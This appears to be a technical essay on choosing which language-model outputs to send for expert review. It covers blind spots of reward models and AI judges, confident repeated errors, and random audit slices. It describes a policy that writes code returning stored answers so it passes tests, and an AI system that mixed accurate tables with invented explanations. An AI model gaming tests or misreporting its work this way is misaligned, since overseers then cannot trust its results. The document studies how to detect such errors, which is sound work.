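Makhijani and colleagues cite Meta's quarterly enforcement report for the third quarter of 2020, when Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech. The company had found about 95% of them before a user reported them, and hate speech made up 0.10–0.11% of content views. The number of pieces acted on could rise because detection improved or because there was more hate speech. The 95% covers only hate speech that Facebook acted on, so it could be the same even if the company had missed nine pieces for each one it acted on. The share of views, known as *prevalence*, is the most useful figure because it measures how much hate speech users still saw after moderation.

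*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a case study of Facebook and the Capitol riot, notes that the reports have no figures for individual countries. It recommends publishing how long posts stayed up before removal, how many people saw them, and how much of their potential audience the removal kept from seeing them. This last measure corresponds to the chance that review prevents the harm. Removing a post after it has had 90% of its views prevents at most a tenth of the harm, but counts the same as any other removal.

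### From posts to model outputs

A team reviewing model outputs can use the same score, but it has less information for most of the terms:

| | Post on a platform | Answer to a user | Output in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if it stands | Severity times predicted views | Depends on what one user does with it | None directly, but the policy may repeat the fault |
| Chance that review prevents the harm | Falls as views accumulate | Near zero once the user has acted | High if the verdict arrives before the update |
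| Warnings from outside | User reports | Complaints, if the user notices the error | None |

Posts and model outputs differ most in reach. A platform can count a post's views and predict how many more will follow, but a model's answer usually has one reader. The closest equivalent is how often the same fault recurs. If 1,000 users a day ask about the same drug interaction and the policy usually gives the same wrong answer, one expert's correction can prevent far more harm than the single answer would have done. The team could multiply severity by the number of similar requests, but would have to decide which requests are similar. Outputs in training, which no user sees, can do harm only through the policy's later behaviour, so a measure of expected change is a better guide for them than stakes.

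Users' reports are also less helpful for model outputs than for posts, because people recognise a threat in a post but a patient often can't recognise a plausible wrong dose. A team that relies on complaints to estimate harm will underrate the errors that most need an expert. It can instead ask experts to assign each kind of request to one of a few broad levels of harm, such as 1 for trivia and 100 for dosing. The example with 1,000 outputs suggests that such crude levels work as long as requests are rarely assigned to the wrong one.

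Calibrating several graders against experts' verdicts should work well for model outputs too, since scores from different reward models and AI judges aren't comparable either, and a policy changes its behaviour during training, as people do to evade moderation. The difficulty is getting enough labels. Meta's system learned from about 2 million reviews a day, whereas a team with 20 expert verdicts in some range of scores would estimate a 10% error rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

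Timing matters most for agents that can act, for example by sending a payment. An expert can prevent harm only if the agent waits for approval, so every pending action adds to a queue like the one in Makhijani and colleagues' simulation. A team that schedules its experts to be busy 99% of the time can expect long delays, and may do better by requiring approval for fewer kinds of action.

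## Errors that no rule flags, and how rules are combined

A rule can select an error only if the error shows the sign that the rule measures, and some errors show no such sign. For example, the policy may give a wrong answer confidently, in wording that resembles good answers, and every reward model and AI judge may accept it with an unremarkable reward. An expert who reads only selected outputs won't see this error. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the same problem in a photo classifier, where a person checks a photo only when the classifier is unsure whether it shows a cat.

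### Five errors and seven signals

Suppose a policy makes these five errors:

- An answer about a heart drug cites an invented paper with plausible authors and a real journal.
- A proof reaches the right result, but one step relies on a condition that the proof never established.
- A program returns stored answers for the inputs in the test file and fails on others.
- A fluent assessment of a job applicant rates the person as inexperienced because of an informal writing style.
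- One answer in 10,000 recommends a common painkiller dose to a user whose kidney disease makes it dangerous.

The entries below are inferences from how each score works, not measurements.

| Signal | Invented citation | Proof gap | Test-specific code | Biased assessment | Dangerous dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | No | No | No | No | No |
| Disagreement between models | No | Maybe | Yes | No | Maybe |
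| The policy's confidence and consistency | Maybe | No | No | No | No |
| Highest reward | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | No |
| Novelty | No | No | Maybe | No | No |
| Expected change | No | No | No | No | No |
| Expected stakes | Maybe | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

Uncertainty and expected change miss all five errors because both depend on the label being in doubt. If a reward model gives an answer a 99% chance of acceptance, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01, compared with about 0.25 for a near-tie.

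Graders that can't look up a paper miss an invented citation, and resampling the policy exposes it only if each sample cites a different paper.

The proof gap doesn't change the final answer, so repeated samples agree. A stronger judge might notice it. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), OpenAI models checked Qwen2.5 7B's solutions to hard competition problems. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong solutions, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted between 5% and 9%. These solutions had wrong final answers, so gaps in otherwise correct proofs are probably harder to catch. On school mathematics, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. A judge that works well today may therefore miss a larger share of errors as the policy improves.

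A program written to pass specific tests without solving the task earns full reward, as does every program that passes by solving it, so reward can't distinguish the two. An AI judge that reads the code can disagree with the test results, and that disagreement can be used to select the program for expert review. Selecting novel outputs helps only while the trick is rare.

Judges that share a model's bias will accept its biased assessment of a job applicant. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on inferring a writer's age from style. The models that misjudged age most severely stated 73–88% confidence. Three of the six were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so sending their low-confidence answers to an expert would have caught fewer errors than choosing answers at random.

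Selecting outputs by expected stakes should catch the one with the dangerous dose, provided the team rates every dosing question as high-risk. A rule that rates risk from the answer's wording could miss it, because the same dose is safe for most people.

### Searching for confident errors

Researchers call confident errors *unknown unknowns*. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) explains why random checks rarely find them. Suppose 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and a classifier is 95% accurate on both kinds of page. A reviewer would read about 20,000 random pages to find one page of hate speech that the classifier missed, and about 1,000 of those pages would be false alarms.

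Researchers paid people to find pages that a hate speech classifier got wrong. Workers earned up to 50 cents for each confirmed error, with higher pay when the classifier had been more confident. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. The researchers then made the two kinds of error separate tasks.

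They compared the workers' results with a common quality check, a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's range of scores:

| Classifier | Errors in the spread-out sample | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | Over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The classifier had been fully confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found. These errors formed patterns, since a new model trained on some of them could classify others. That model did poorly on the errors from the spread-out sample, so the two methods were finding different kinds of error.

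A team can do the same with language models by asking experts to write prompts they expect the policy to answer badly. This search can't show how common an error is in normal use, because the experts choose prompts for difficulty.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated part of the search. They took predictions with confidence above 65% and grouped them by features and confidence. The reviewer checked one item from each group, and a bandit algorithm then chose more often from groups that had produced many errors or had received few checks.

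Suppose 1,000 confident answers form four equal groups. In one group 40% are wrong, and in the others 1%. Reviewing 100 answers at random would find about 11 errors. Reviewing five answers from each group would find about two errors in the bad group, and using the other 80 reviews there would find about 32 more. There is an 8% risk that the first five reviews of the bad group find no errors.

On all four datasets, the method found errors more efficiently than selecting outputs at random, by lowest confidence or by distance from the training data. In three of them, the researchers had planted the bias, for example by training an image classifier only on black dogs and on cats that weren't black, so that it mistook white dogs for cats. The method depends on errors forming groups that the available features can separate. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018)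 found that picking the least confident predictions did best under one measure that rewards a varied set of errors, and attributed this to a flaw in the measure.

Another option is to write explicit checks that ignore confidence. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) applied such checks to video analysis, including one for detected objects that flicker. The checks caught errors with confidence as high as the 94th percentile, and also found mistakes in human labels. A similar check for the invented citation would be a program that looks up every cited paper. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* recommends tracing each claim to a source file, partly because of a case in which an AI system combined accurate tables with invented explanations.

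### Confident errors in language models

Language models often give the same wrong answer every time, and semantic entropy misses these errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, repeated in all 15 extra samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Sampling can therefore reveal a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

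A second model can help detect errors that the first model repeats. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

That low overlap is consistent with the earlier figures on shared wrong answers, which covered only questions that both models got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, but at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Sending an expert every question on which the models disagree would therefore catch most errors, but the queue could be very long.

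*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which four models agreed on an answer that the key marked wrong. The models were wrong on four of them, each time because of a shared convention. In one, all four gave the heat of a reaction per mole, while the question required it per gram.

A model may give a wrong answer with high confidence even when it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then changed the context. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. Among the resulting wrong answers, 10–40% had a confidence above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, but *HACK* (2025) again found such errors in larger and instruction-tuned models.

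Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers per question from Qwen3 8B. All eight agreed on 59% of the medical exam questions in MedQA, and 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

The method challenges each unanimous answer by having the model search for evidence against it, then answer eight more times with the retrieved documents in its context. This changed 14–26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of right ones. At the midpoints of those ranges, the challenge would flag about 20 of the 100 wrong answers and 28 of the 646 right ones, a lift of about 3. The method also checks whether the reasons for the eight answers support each other. With both checks and a threshold set on calibration data, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions with a 9.0% error rate. An expert who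 took the other 45% would see about 63% of the errors, a lift of only 1.4.

These errors are also hard to recognise by reading. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a study of a language model that runs on users' devices, trained a classifier to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones by their visible features. Its AUROC was 0.55, reported as equivalent to chance. Sampling five answers did better than any signal from one answer, but sampling helps little when the question leaves out a definition needed to answer it. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), stated confidence and disagreement across ten samples each had an AUROC of about 0.62 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

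### How selection changes the labels

Selection also affects the value of the expert's labels, because the labelled set no longer resembles the pool. Of 500 outputs chosen by a rule, 10% may be bad when only 2% of the pool is, so the error rate the expert finds is a poor estimate of the policy's. In text classification, labels were similarly concentrated near the boundary between classes. Training on such a set can also do harm. Rajput and colleagues fine-tuned small models only on the questions whose answers a verifier had rejected, using a stronger model's answers as the correct ones, and every model got worse. The unfamiliar style of the new answers may be part of the cause, and they ran each experiment only once.

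The selected items may also be harder for experts to judge, though the evidence is indirect. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found that a model grading students' work was less confident on items that people also found difficult. Human annotators also agreed less often on the pairs that Jung and colleagues' judges declined to judge. Neither result measures how often experts are wrong.

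Even a modest increase in expert mistakes would matter. Suppose the queue holds 400 outputs, 40 of them bad. An expert who misjudges 5% of outputs rejects 38 bad ones and 18 good ones, so about a third of the rejections are mistakes. An expert who misjudges 15% rejects 34 bad outputs and 54 good ones, so most of the rejections are mistakes. Outputs can also mislead the expert. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a randomised trial in which physicians who saw wrong suggestions from a language model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy.

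Finally, labels chosen for one model may not suit its successor, and the evidence for this is more direct. Text classifiers sometimes learned less from data that another model had selected than from a random sample, and Lin and colleagues found that the best preference data for one version of Gemma were the worst for another. Chang and colleagues tested a partial remedy on recognising names in text, using artificial data and labels produced by a model. Selecting items whose uncertainty was falling fastest, instead of those with the highest uncertainty, made the labels more useful after a change of model.

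### Filtering in stages and building a varied batch

A common way to combine rules is to apply one that takes little compute to everything and one that takes more to what remains. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are bad. A classifier keeps 2,000 outputs, including 160 of the bad ones, and a strong judge picks 400 of these, including 120 bad ones. Together they capture 80% × 75% = 60% of the bad outputs. Even a perfect judge couldn't recover the 40 bad outputs that the classifier discarded.

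The filter's own statistics don't show how many errors it misses. In one of Rajput and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics questions, and a verifier replaced the answers it rejected with those of a stronger model. By the verifier's estimate, about 3% of the final answers were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%.

Other methods combine uncertainty with diversity, so that a batch doesn't fill up with near-copies. BADGE, from 2019, calculates the gradient each item would produce if the model's prediction were right. For a preference pair, the gradient's length is $(1-p)\lVert x\rVert$, where $p$ is now the predicted chance of the more likely verdict. The tied pair A and the confident pair B from the section on expected change have gradients of length 0.5 and 0.4. BADGE then picks items one at a time, with a probability proportional to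 the squared distance between an item's gradient and the nearest one already picked. Suppose the pool also has a near-copy of A, with a gradient of length 0.48 in the same direction. Once A is in the batch, the squared distance is 0.0004 for the copy and 0.41 for B, so B is about 1,000 times as likely as the copy to be picked next.

Uncertainty herding, from 2025, instead scores the batch as a whole:

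$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i\,\max_{j\in S\cup L}k(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $u_i$ is the uncertainty of item $i$, $k$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, $S$ is the new batch, and $L$ is the existing labels. Suppose the pool holds 100 nearly identical answers, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, and one garbled answer with an uncertainty of 1. Labelling one of the 100 adds about 10 to the sum, and labelling the garbled answer adds 1. Uncertainty sampling would start with the garbled answer. Uncertainty herding would label one of the 100 first and then move on, because a second label in that group adds almost nothing.

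Both methods still miss blind spots, where the model is wrong but confident. With $p=0.99$ and $\lVert x\rVert=1$, the gradient has a length of only 0.01, and an uncertainty near zero adds almost nothing to the sum.

### Splitting the budget

A team can instead reserve part of the budget for confident answers. In CoAct, Xu and colleagues split 300 checks per round. Some went to the questions on which the policy's answers agreed least. The rest went to questions with high agreement that were far from any question on which the checker had already confirmed the policy's preferred answer.

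In the last round with Llama 3 8B, the policy's choice between two answers was wrong on 83–87% of the questions selected by distance. The error rate was 70–74% when the questions with the least agreement were picked from the same group, and much lower with random selection. So novelty can find confident errors when the team measures it as distance from verified successes. This may not hold for unanimous errors, because the method did best when "high agreement" meant only four or five matching answers out of eight. The checker, GPT-5 with the correct answers, was also more reliable than most experts.

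### What a random slice can show

None of these combinations can show how many errors they miss. For that, a team needs a random slice. Suppose it spends 400 of its 500 reviews on a rule's choices and 100 on outputs drawn at random from those that the rule passed over. If a fraction $q$ of the passed-over outputs are bad, the chance that all 100 are good is $(1-q)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when

$$q=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 2.95\%$$

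If the expert finds no bad output in the slice, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the outputs the rule passed over are bad. That could still be almost 300 in every 10,000.

| Random reviews, none of them bad | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Bad outputs that could remain per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
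| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |

Finding no bad outputs in a slice is weak evidence that few errors remain. In the pool of 10,000 outputs with 200 bad ones, a rule with 10% precision finds 40 of them in 400 reviews and leaves 160 among the other 9,600. A random slice of 100 from those 9,600 would contain no bad outputs 19% of the time. If it contains two, the team can estimate that 2% of the 9,600 are bad, or about 190, though the upper limit is 6.2%.

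In this example, the team misses few bad outputs by using 100 reviews on the slice instead of the rule. The rule would have found at most about ten with those reviews, and the slice finds one or two. The slice also provides labels that don't depend on the current model, which helps when the team replaces that model.

The limit assumes that the expert recognises every bad output. If the expert notices only half of them, finding none in a slice of 100 rules out only error rates above 5.9%. This is a serious concern for blind spots, because the expert may also miss the errors that every grader misses.

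Random reviews are also a slow way to find rare errors. If a dangerous dose appears once in 10,000 answers, a random sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including it, and ruling out a rate that high would take about 30,000 reviews with no such error. Experts who write questions about kidney disease would find it much sooner.

Random checks are better for measuring blind spots than for repairing them. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, a verifier accepted every answer within a fixed blind region, and the system trained on corrections to the answers the verifier rejected. After training, 25% of the delivered answers were wrong. Adding random checks of 40% of the items to the training data lowered the error rate only to 22%, because most checks fell where the verifier already worked. Using four verifiers with independent blind regions instead lowered it to 14%, but required four times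 as much verification. Real verifiers' blind spots overlap, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

Results from small slices can be pooled if the policy stays the same. Ten weekly slices of 100 with no errors lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.3%. The policy changes during training, so the team has to draw a new slice at each checkpoint it wants to measure.
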